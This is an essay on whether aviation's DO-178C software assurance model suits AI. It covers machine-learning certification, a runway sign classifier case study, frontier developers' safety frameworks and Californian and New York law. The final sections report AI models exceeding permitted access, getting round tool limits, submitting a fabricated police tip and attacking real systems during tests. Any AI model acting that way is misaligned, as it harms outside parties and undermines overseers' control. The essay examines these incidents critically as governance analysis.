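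Inspectors may also interpret objectives differently because their attitudes differ. In 2008, an independent review team found wide variation in "regulatory ideology" among FAA staff (General Aviation News, 2010). Clearer objectives would not necessarily make a strict inspector and a lenient one agree.

In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to find the root causes of inconsistent interpretation. Businesses had complained of unfair competition and unpredictable decisions, according to AIN's *FAA regulatory board address consistency concerns* (2017). The FAA responded with its *Detailed Implementation Plan for the Federal Aviation Administration Modernization and Reform Act* (2015), which included linking guidance to the regulations it explains, reviewing staff training and creating a board to answer questions about interpretation. The FAA had found 21 separate collections of documents it would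 need to review.

The FAA planned to judge the board by how quickly it replied, whether its answers were acceptable and what users thought of it. These measures could show that the board was useful, but not whether two offices would now reach the same decision on the same project.

Nobody appears to have repeated the 1999 survey on a similar scale for DO-178C. The closest later study, *Identification and Evaluation of Shortages, Human and Technical Factors in Quality Assurance* (Yelisetty, Barros and colleagues, 2022), is much smaller. It contacted 39 people who had worked in quality assurance for Brazilian aviation software, and 25 replied. Asked what hindered their work, 13 mentioned a lack of DO-178C knowledge, 12 a lack of cooperation from the people they audited and nine a lack of training.

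Yelisetty and colleagues then interviewed eight of the 25. Six agreed that a lack of DO-178C knowledge was a problem. The two who disagreed each had more than ten years' experience and said the problem was not general. The researchers recruited people they knew, so the sample may not represent the industry, but the results suggest that some companies still struggled with the standard a decade after its publication.

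All these studies rely on what people remember or believe. It would be more direct to test whether assessors interpret an objective the same way. Graydon and Holloway discuss this as one of several research strategies. Several assessors could use the same project records to judge separately whether the project had met the objective. If they disagreed, the committee could rewrite the objective or add worked examples, then test it again with other assessors. AI regulators could do this with a draft objective before any developer's approval depended on it.

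## Whether DO-178C's objectives can be applied to machine learning

Even if all assessors interpreted an objective the same way, they would still have to decide whether an unfamiliar method meets it. Supporters of objective-based standards accept this difficulty because they expect an objective to stay valid after the usual method of meeting it is obsolete. Aviation provides some evidence for this. In the 19 years between DO-178B and DO-178C, engineers adopted object-oriented languages, automatic code generation and mathematical proof, yet the number of Level A objectives only rose from 66 to 71. However, the committee was told to keep the existing approach, so the small change does not prove that the old objectives suited the new methods.

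Rushby thinks the parts of the standard that concern the aircraft, such as requirements, stay current, while new techniques challenge the parts about programming and testing. Machine learning challenges the programming and testing parts more than earlier techniques did, because a training algorithm produces behaviour that no programmer wrote.

### Replacing MC/DC without losing its purposes

DO-178B let a company replace the usual method if the new one satisfied the objective's "intent", but the standard seldom stated that intent. This makes it hard to replace MC/DC, which Rushby says has three purposes: thorough tests, detailed requirements and the absence of unreachable code. Unreachable code is dangerous because it may run if something happens that the requirements did not anticipate.

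All three purposes still make sense for a neural network, but MC/DC no longer serves them, because the code has so few branches. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input ran 100% of a network's code, so a developer could report full coverage after one test.

For a neural network, MC/DC also no longer forces the developer to write detailed requirements, because tests based on the requirement "find the signs" would cover all of the network's code. The missing detail is in the training data, for example in how many pictures show fog, so somebody has to check the data instead.

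Coverage also cannot reveal unintended behaviour in a network. A network that has learned to treat every red rectangle as a runway sign runs the same code as one that recognises signs correctly, so testing leaves no unexecuted code for an engineer to question.

Researchers have proposed other measures of test coverage, such as the share of a network's artificial neurons that the tests activate. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, says these measures need more analysis before they can be assigned to software levels. Even a good measure might replace only part of MC/DC, because pictures taken on clear days could activate every neuron even if the developer had forgotten to consider fog.

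### The authorities' criteria for alternative standards

The joint EASA and FAA task force on alternatives to DO-178C has written down many of the missing purposes. For each process in the aviation standards, its members asked what engineers do, what this should achieve and why. EASA and FAA's *Abstraction Layer* (2023) sets out the twenty resulting criteria.

| Part of the work | Criteria | What the other standard must ensure |
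|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2 | Teams can follow the plans consistently, and everyone concerned agrees to them |
| Specification | 3 | The requirements are complete and correct, the design fits them, and safety engineers hear about added functions |
| Building | 3 | The product implements all its requirements, engineers can detect errors at each step, and hardware comes with instructions for use |
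| Verification | 2 | Tests cover every requirement and exercise every element of the product |
| Transfer | 1 | The factory or operator has what it needs to make or load the right version |
| Special topics | 4 | Software tools, bought-in hardware designs, configuration data and changes by users do not undermine safety |
| Supporting processes | 5 | The team controls versions and changes, reports problems, corrects earlier work and checks that people follow the process |

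Each criterion comes with its reasons and a list of points to check, marked with the levels at which they apply.

The criterion behind structural coverage, titled "Detect unintended function", gives two reasons for measuring coverage: to tell objectively when verification is complete and to rule out unexpected behaviour. Rushby's remaining purpose, detailed requirements, comes under a separate criterion on specification. An assessor who used the whole list would therefore notice if a substitute for MC/DC tested the code well but let the requirements become vague.

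The document excludes machine learning, saying that the challenges go "far beyond the development assurance topics". It also assumes that there are requirements specifying what the product should do. Even without the exclusion, the criterion on unintended functions would be hard to apply. It calls for tests that exercise each element of the product, but a neural network's elements are its weights, and one picture can exercise most of them. Stating an objective's purpose helps people recognise a bad substitute for the objective, but they still have to find a good one.

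### The runway sign classifier

Konstantin Dmitriev, of the Technical University of Munich, and colleagues tried to meet DO-178C's existing objectives with a real neural network. They designed a hypothetical system that recognises airport signs while an aircraft taxis. The network draws a box around each sign in pictures from a forward-facing camera and classifies the sign as a mandatory instruction or information. Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the lettering.

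The same network could serve in three products:

- **A pilot's aid (Level D):** It reads signs aloud. A failure matters little because the pilot can see the signs.
- **A safety monitor (Level C):** It warns the pilot about signs such as "do not enter" and brakes if the pilot does not react.
- **An autonomous aircraft (Level B or A):** It finds its way around the airport by the signs.

For the pilot's aid, the requirements include finding at least three signs in one picture and detecting at least 95% of all signs. The researchers admit they chose the numbers in the system requirements arbitrarily. The 95% figure does not count false alarms, so the team also tested for those by adding pictures of other objects with text on them, in which the network should find nothing.

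The team found no public collection of airport sign pictures, so it generated about 1,000 with a flight simulator and kept 500. It used 55% of these to train the network, 15% to tune it and 30% to test it. It also labelled about 50 frames from YouTube videos of taxiing aircraft. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the combined test pictures.

This score is weaker evidence than it looks. The network did worse on the test pictures at first, and the team studied its failures and corrected the data before testing again, so the final score may overstate its accuracy. There are also few real frames. If each counted as one independent trial, a perfect score on 50 would show only that the network misses fewer than about 6% of signs, at 95% confidence. That is not quite enough to confirm that the network meets the 95% requirement on real frames alone.

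### The argument for Level D

The argument depends on where the trained network fits among DO-178C's documents. The written requirements and the training images count as high-level requirements. The team trains the network before the software process begins, then treats the trained network as the low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, includes an example in which a model serves as the low-level requirements.

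DO-178C does not require checks of low-level requirements at Level D, so it does not matter that a network's weights cannot be traced to particular functions. Reviewers check the written requirements and the images, and testers check whether the finished program finds signs in good and poor conditions.

Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet all the necessary Level D objectives. They list eleven for development and verification but leave three outside the study. These three concern the software's architecture, loading the program onto the aircraft's computer and showing that it works there. They think machine learning makes little difference to this work. The project meets two other objectives automatically, because the same text serves as both system and software requirements, leaving nothing to compare. The team did not carry out a formal safety assessment because there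 was no aircraft to assess.

The argument is a fair use of the standard, but it relies on placing the network where Level D assessors do not examine it. It therefore offers no way to meet the objectives that apply when failures are more serious.

### A second network for Level C

At Level C, assessors do check the low-level requirements. To reach this level, *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) adds a second network and a monitor that compares the two. The second network has a different structure, and a different person built it in another programming language and trained it on pictures from another flight simulator. These differences are meant to reduce the chance that both networks make the same mistake. The researchers argue that each network then needs to meet only Level D for the whole system to meet Level C.

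The monitor accepts a result if both networks report the same kind of sign and their boxes overlap enough. It measures overlap as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The team set a lenient minimum of 0.32. Two equal boxes, one shifted sideways by half its width, score one third and still pass. The team chose this minimum to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and did not base it on how large an error would be dangerous.

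The researchers then analysed 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. By their count, the project met 14 directly and four by testing the networks instead of the finished code. They justified the other five by citing the "architectural mitigation", meaning the second network and the monitor. But in their detailed table, only four of these five rely on the mitigation. The fifth concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control one another. The study did not check this, though ordinary methods could.

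The table below gives some of the 23, with the researchers' view of whether EASA's 2023 guidance on machine learning has a matching objective.

| DO-178C or DO-331 objective | How the project dealt with it | Match in EASA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| The project develops low-level requirements | The trained networks count as these | Yes |
| Low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements | Tests of the networks | Yes |
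| The test cases for the model are correct | A check that the test pictures cover the requirements | Partly |
| The finished code complies with the low-level requirements | Tests of the networks only | Yes |
| Low-level requirements trace to high-level requirements | Second network and monitor | No |
| Safety engineers hear about derived low-level requirements | Second network and monitor | No |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | Second network and monitor | No |
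| Tests run every statement in the code | Second network and monitor | No |

A second network does not make the first one's weights traceable or its tests more complete. The project left the last four objectives in the table unmet and argued that the design limits the harm. An authority may accept that argument, but it is not a claim of compliance. The argument also depends on the networks failing in different situations, and Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program showed that separately written software often fails on the same inputs. If fog hides a sign from both networks, their outputs match and the sign is missed. If only one network detects it, the monitor marks the output as invalid, so the design protects better against false alarms than against missed signs.

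The researchers left out planning, configuration management, quality assurance, dealings with the certification authority, and writing and checking the source code, all of which they considered much the same for any software. They judged compliance themselves and left the autonomous version, where a failure could be catastrophic, for later work.

### New aviation standards for machine learning

EASA's approach to machine learning, which it calls "learning assurance", combines new objectives with old ones. The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines learning assurance as activities that build confidence that the training data are correct and complete and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. DO-178C has no direct equivalent of either, because programmers do not normally derive ordinary software from examples. The 2023 guidance still requires a product to meet its requirements,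 but the table shows that it has no match for several DO-178C objectives on tracing and covering the steps between the requirements and the finished product. Dmitriev and colleagues suspect that some other omissions, such as the lack of an objective for checking test procedures, are gaps in the guidance.

The industry's own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is a joint project of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body. It sets out a process for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI. The draft introduces the "ML constituent", a group of hardware or software items, at least one of which contains a trained model. This adds a level between the whole system and its separate items, so engineers can consider the model together with the parts around it.

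The first version will cover only models that stop learning before they enter service (frozen models) and were trained on examples labeled with the right answer (supervised learning). The sign classifier would qualify, but a system that learned to taxi by trial and error would not.

The joint working group began in 2019 and published a statement of concerns in 2020. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. The group's web page has given different target dates at different times: December 2025, June 2026 and December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still counts ED-324 among almost 150 standards under development.

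EASA's regulations are also unfinished. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency published its first proposal in November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA extended its concept paper, which sets out its thinking ahead of the rules, to cover reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a person may be absent during the operation.

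By June 2026 the working group had spent seven years on ED-324, as long as the DO-178C committee took to revise an existing standard. The EU's general standards for high-risk AI are also late, so the delay is not unique to aviation. The group started more than three years before ChatGPT was released. If the second version of ED-324 took as long to appear as DO-178C did after DO-178B, it would come out around 2045. Committees could move faster than that, but an AI standard whose objectives depended on one training method would need frequent revision.

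### From a sign classifier to a general-purpose model

A deployed language model may be frozen, as ED-324 requires, but much of its behaviour is shaped by reinforcement learning, which the standard does not cover. Extending the standard to cover it would remove only one obstacle. The sign classifier also has two advantages that a general-purpose model lacks.

The first advantage is that the right answer is known, since anyone can look at a picture and say whether it contains a runway sign. Experts may disagree, however, about how a language model should answer a request for advice on a business plan.

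The classifier's developers could also list its operating conditions. For Level C they named three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways position. They tagged every picture with the conditions it shows and used a tool to count how many pictures covered each requirement, such as the 48 taken in snow.

Even this short list allows 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 combinations, while the tool's table covers only 552 pictures, so many combinations must be missing. Some, such as snow in San Diego, hardly matter. An engineer can see which combinations are missing and decide whether to add them. The developer of a general-purpose model has no complete list of conditions to check for gaps.

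DO-178C assumes throughout that someone has written requirements for the product and can compare the product with them, and these differences undermine that assumption. The Overarching Properties have the same problem, since they also need a description of what the product should do. A standard that let an AI developer choose any method of showing that a model meets its requirements would be of little use without adequate requirements.

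### The debate over specifications

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has urged AI safety researchers to write the missing requirements. In 2022 he imagined "hundreds of pages of documentation" describing the right behaviour and the acceptable errors for each kind of use. The online essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* responds to him. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system about as capable as the most capable people. The essay's author, an AI safety researcher, previously worked at an engineering company that built instruments for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere.

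Those engineers knew exactly what each instrument had to do, such as deliver a measurement at fixed intervals with limited noise, and what heat, vibration and radiation it would meet. They also had models of how it worked. They used tests both to see whether the instrument passed and to compare measurements with those models, which let them predict how it would behave in conditions they could not reproduce on Earth.

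The essay then imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for its cloud computing business, because such businesses did not exist. The AI would be valuable because it could do things its developer had not thought of, so a full specification is impossible. The author still considers the engineers' methods the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, but does not know how to apply them. A specification might have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions.

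Readers offered several replies:

- **Write down what the AI must not do.** The law already does this for people. The author objects that a capable AI would find loopholes in the letter of any list. If it reliably followed the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would be enough.
- **Make AI reliable at narrow tasks first.** A developer might, for example, show that a model resists a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. The author compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain.
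- **Specify the training data.** This resembles the classifier project, which treated its pictures as requirements, but for a general-purpose model somebody would still have to say which data lead to good behaviour.
- **Specify the unwanted outcomes.** Engineers would identify the states in which an outcome could occur and design the system to stay out of them. The reader who proposed this gave the example of equipment that must not be struck by lightning, so it must never be outside in a thunderstorm.

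One reader also pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their current models, covering topics such as medical advice and biological weapons. A developer can therefore specify some behaviour without foreseeing every use, but the specification may be incomplete, and the model may not follow it in situations unlike those in training.

Specifying unwanted outcomes is the most useful proposal for a standard. It draws on Nancy Leveson's methods for preventing industrial accidents and resembles the hazard analysis that comes before DO-178C in an aircraft project. Engineers could write complete requirements for a guard that blocks large payments, and check the guard against DO-178C's objectives, without knowing everything the model behind it might do.

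Another reader suggested a switch that cuts a data centre's power and has no network connection. It too would be simple enough to specify and test, though somebody would have to recognise when to use it.

This approach works best when the dangerous step happens outside the model, where a simpler device can block it. It is much weaker when the answer itself is harmful, such as subtly wrong medical advice or an idea that helps someone build a weapon. No simple program can recognise all such answers, so the developer would have to rely on tests of the model or on a second model to check its answers.

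Some of DO-178C would still apply to the model. At Level A, 21 of the 71 objectives concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority. Dmitriev and colleagues think machine learning projects can meet these at any software level. For a language model, these objectives could require the developer to record which data, training code and weights produced each release, and to show that staff followed the approved plan. An inspector could check both without a full specification of the model's behaviour.

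Most of the other 50 objectives depend on requirements. A developer that replaced a full specification with a list of unwanted outcomes could show only that the model avoids those outcomes. Boeing's experience with MCAS shows that such a list can easily miss a danger.

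## What AI developers do when they write their own safety processes

Frontier developers already choose which dangers to prepare for and how to test for them. Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. If companies that choose their own methods tend to settle on the same ones, the frameworks published over the three years since then should contain similar methods. A regulator could then adopt the shared activities as a baseline instead of inventing one.

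### The frameworks on five points

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. A "misaligned" model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
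| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
| Thresholds | Four, described in words | "High" and "critical" levels for each risk | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
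| Tests | The company chooses them and publishes results in a Risk Report every three to six months | Automated tests, with deeper studies by experts | "Early warning" tests before the first outside release of a new frontier model |
| At a threshold | Apply the planned safeguards and explain the risk that remains | Safeguards before release at "high", and during development too at "critical" | Assess the remaining risk, with a safety case at critical levels |
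| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board | The company's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | "The appropriate governance function" |

Other companies' frameworks differ more. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Staff would use expert testing to judge whether a model met the threshold of uniquely enabling a particular catastrophe. If safeguards could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development, with senior managers making the decision.

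xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control, and relied on scores. A model was acceptable if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The company would add safeguards until a model met these limits, and intended to make named staff responsible for each risk. An inspector could check such limits easily, but a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure would pass.

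Developers also change their lists of risks for reasons other than new evidence of danger. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, arguing that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. A year later OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices meet Californian law and the EU code of practice. It has a section on harmful manipulation, one of four risks that every signatory of the code's safety chapter has to assess. The law seems to have brought OpenAI closer to Google on this point, after OpenAI had chosen to move further away.

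### Which activities the companies share

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the safety policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and identified nine recurring elements. The companies set capability thresholds, protect model weights, plan safeguards for deployment and describe when they would halt deployment or development. They intend their tests to bring out a model's full abilities, and plan to run them during training and both before and after deployment. They also provide for oversight and for revising their policies.

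METR warns that the policies still differ substantially. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields instead of focusing only on catastrophes, while xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely on numerical benchmarks much more than most. The nine elements are mostly headings under which each company writes something different. For example, the three largest developers all try to identify the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research, but they define it differently.

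| Company | How much faster AI progress must be | What counts as full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace, with AI a plausible main cause | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost |
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | A research agent better than any human scientist |
| Google | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Models could do the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost |

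A company whose progress tripled could pass Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's. Google's wording would leave its own staff to decide.

Security is closer to a true baseline. Google and Anthropic both refer to a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that grades defences from level 1 to level 5 by how capable an attacker they should stop. Both recommend roughly level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Google adopts the scale's goals but not its lists of measures, so the companies share something like an objective and choose how to meet it. But neither promises to reach level 4 alone. Google stresses that the whole field must adopt it, and Anthropic includes it among recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

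Anthropic and OpenAI also now act when they cannot rule out a danger. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You* records that Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had confirmed that the model needed them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Google leaves a similar margin by using "alert thresholds" meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. A regulator could reasonably make this practice a general requirement, although companies would still disagree about how much evidence is enough to rule out a danger.

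The similarities between companies' frameworks are weak evidence that the companies discovered the same good practices independently. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he helped METR develop the idea of such frameworks and pitch it to companies in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise frameworks with thresholds, so most later authors started from the same outline. Google's framework cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's in a footnote. Bloomfield and Rushby had expected this kind of copying.

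### Outside grades

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has graded the frameworks most closely. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues checked 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

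The gap between 35% and 52% is the most useful result for the question of a baseline, because it means that even the best framework lacked many practices that some other company had already written down. Nearly all the companies also failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, though that criterion is debatable because such risks are so hard to measure.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on overall safety. In December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and five other companies received grades in the D range. Both assessments came before the 2026 frameworks and relied largely on what companies had published, so a company could raise its score by writing a better document without changing what its staff do.

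### Exceptions that depend on rivals

The three largest developers share one feature that is not among METR's nine elements. Each can take competitors' weak safeguards into account when it decides what is acceptable:

- **OpenAI** may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025.
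- **Google** may count a release as adding little risk if similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public.
- **Anthropic** may argue that its models add little to risks that other developers already create. If that argument plays a major role, the board and an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

The reasoning is sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, refusing to release a similar one achieves little. But the exceptions could reinforce each other. Suppose one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards. A second relaxes its own because the marginal risk is now small, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. The industry's standard has then fallen without any company breaking its framework. Prescriptive rules for all companies would prevent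 this, because a competitor's behaviour would not change what the law required.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times and published its reasons, so those revisions are the best record of how a developer's self-written process changes over time.

| Version | What became looser | What became stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between full assessments instead of three, and general requirements in place of fixed test methods | A threshold for AI research, and written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
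| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional commitment to keep risk acceptable | Regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Only some staff, at least 200, must see fully unredacted reports | The trust can demand outside review, and the company must disclose redactions |

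The first version of Anthropic's safety process prescribed several specific methods. Testers had to use 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities, and leave a sixfold safety margin between the model and a threshold. Anthropic dropped these requirements after 13 months. It had found that particular methods could become outdated, that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve their techniques, and that nobody could predict the right margin with confidence.

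In version 2.0 Anthropic also replaced lists of safeguards with statements of what the safeguards had to achieve. By version 3.0 it considered even a list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and preferred to specify the kind of argument a developer should make. In less than two and a half years, the company moved from something like a checklist, through objectives, to something like a safety case. This supports the view that committees would struggle to prescribe tests for frontier models, because Anthropic knew its own models best and still could not keep the methods it wrote current for much more than a year.

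The security change in version 2.2 is harder to explain by scientific progress. Anthropic stopped requiring its stricter standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model's weights. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting dangerous help, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. The argument may be right, but an aircraft manufacturer that wanted to narrow a requirement just before having to meet it would first need to convince the aviation authority.

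Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes its central promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that promise. Anthropic now says that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the world could become less safe. It promises to delay its most capable models only when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe, though it remains free to pause at other times.

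GovAI thinks being honest about such limits is better than keeping commitments that a company would not honour in practice. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Karnofsky says one original aim was to create a "forcing function", a deadline that makes a company build safeguards because it cannot proceed without them. The roadmap is meant to keep some of this pressure, but its goals are not binding and Anthropic grades its own progress.

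Some later revisions clarify definitions that proved hard to apply. Readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer either to AI's abilities or to the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 settled on abilities, and the current text gives an example. If progress normally multiplied the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

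Under Version 3.4, the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster while other factors, such as a shortage of chips, slowed it by the same amount. The overall pace would be unchanged, even though the company might have made far less progress without AI. Anthropic's reason for this choice is that the speedup and the slowdown might continue to cancel out. But a different company could reasonably choose the opposite, and no outside body had to agree on which reading was right.

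### When a company departs from its own text

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short of its first policy. It completed one round of tests three days late. It replaced placeholder tasks for measuring autonomy without first amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin.

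A three-day delay hardly matters, but weak elicitation could lead testers to miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. It responded by improving its tracking and rewriting the policy to allow longer intervals, clarify what staff could change and remove the required margin. Under DO-178C, a team that had skipped a planned activity could not correct the lapse by editing the plan on its own authority.

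Ambiguous wording can make it hard to tell whether a company has followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. An authority that had reviewed the framework beforehand could have asked OpenAI which reading it intended.

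Critics had already complained that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left too much open. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no standard for how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. A company that promises adequate safeguards can hardly break that promise if it also decides what is adequate.

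### What California and New York require

The Midas Project's complaint had legal weight because California's SB 53 obliges large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must explain how they:

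- set thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess whether a model has reached them;
- reduce the risk and use outside assessors;
- protect model weights;
- manage risks from using models inside the company.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company must review its framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

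New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed the legislature's proposed ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

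### Whether anyone must approve a framework

Neither the two states nor the EU code requires an official to approve a framework before the company uses it, though the code's signatories must send their frameworks to the AI Office. Company executives and boards give the approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Google's framework gives much less detail about who is responsible. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, calls the framework's new governance section thin and notes that it still relies on internal judgement.

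Under DO-178C, the authority reviews a project's plan, and the project then has to follow it. SB 53 requires developers to follow their plans, but not to have an authority review them first. This gives developers a reason to make vague commitments. A developer that promised to test every model for three weeks could be fined for stopping after two, while one that promised "appropriate" testing probably could not. In aviation, the authority can counter this by rejecting a plan that is too vague to check.

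Publishing safety frameworks puts some pressure on developers. Critics compared new versions with old ones within days of release and found the important changes. California now requires a company that weakens its framework to explain why, but the explanation doesn't have to convince anyone.

An AI authority could start reviewing frameworks without knowing how to make a model safe. It could ask whether each promise is specific enough to check and whether two readers would understand it the same way. These questions would have caught the disputed wording in OpenAI's framework. Judging whether the planned tests are good enough would take much more expertise.

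### Anthropic's unintended actions in 2026

A self-written process can also fail in areas that the framework barely covers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get round limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

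Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test that told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not ban submitting forms. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model submitted a form saying it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

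The staff who wrote those instructions listed unwanted actions, but the list was incomplete. Readers of the essay on high-reliability engineering debated this weakness in theory. A rule against contacting anyone outside the company would have covered the case, but it would also have ruled out many of the tasks the test was designed to produce.

Anthropic did not tell the police about the model's false tip until 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it on 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went no further because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". California's 15-day reporting deadline would probably not have applied, because it covers only incidents connected with catastrophic harm.

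More serious incidents had taken even longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests built by an evaluation partner. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

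Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the models had done, and found three of the cases. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August the company came across that set and found a fourth case, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

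The configuration error and the model's behaviour were both at fault. When researchers at Anthropic rewrote parts of one transcript to give stronger signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. Better containment would have prevented the damage.

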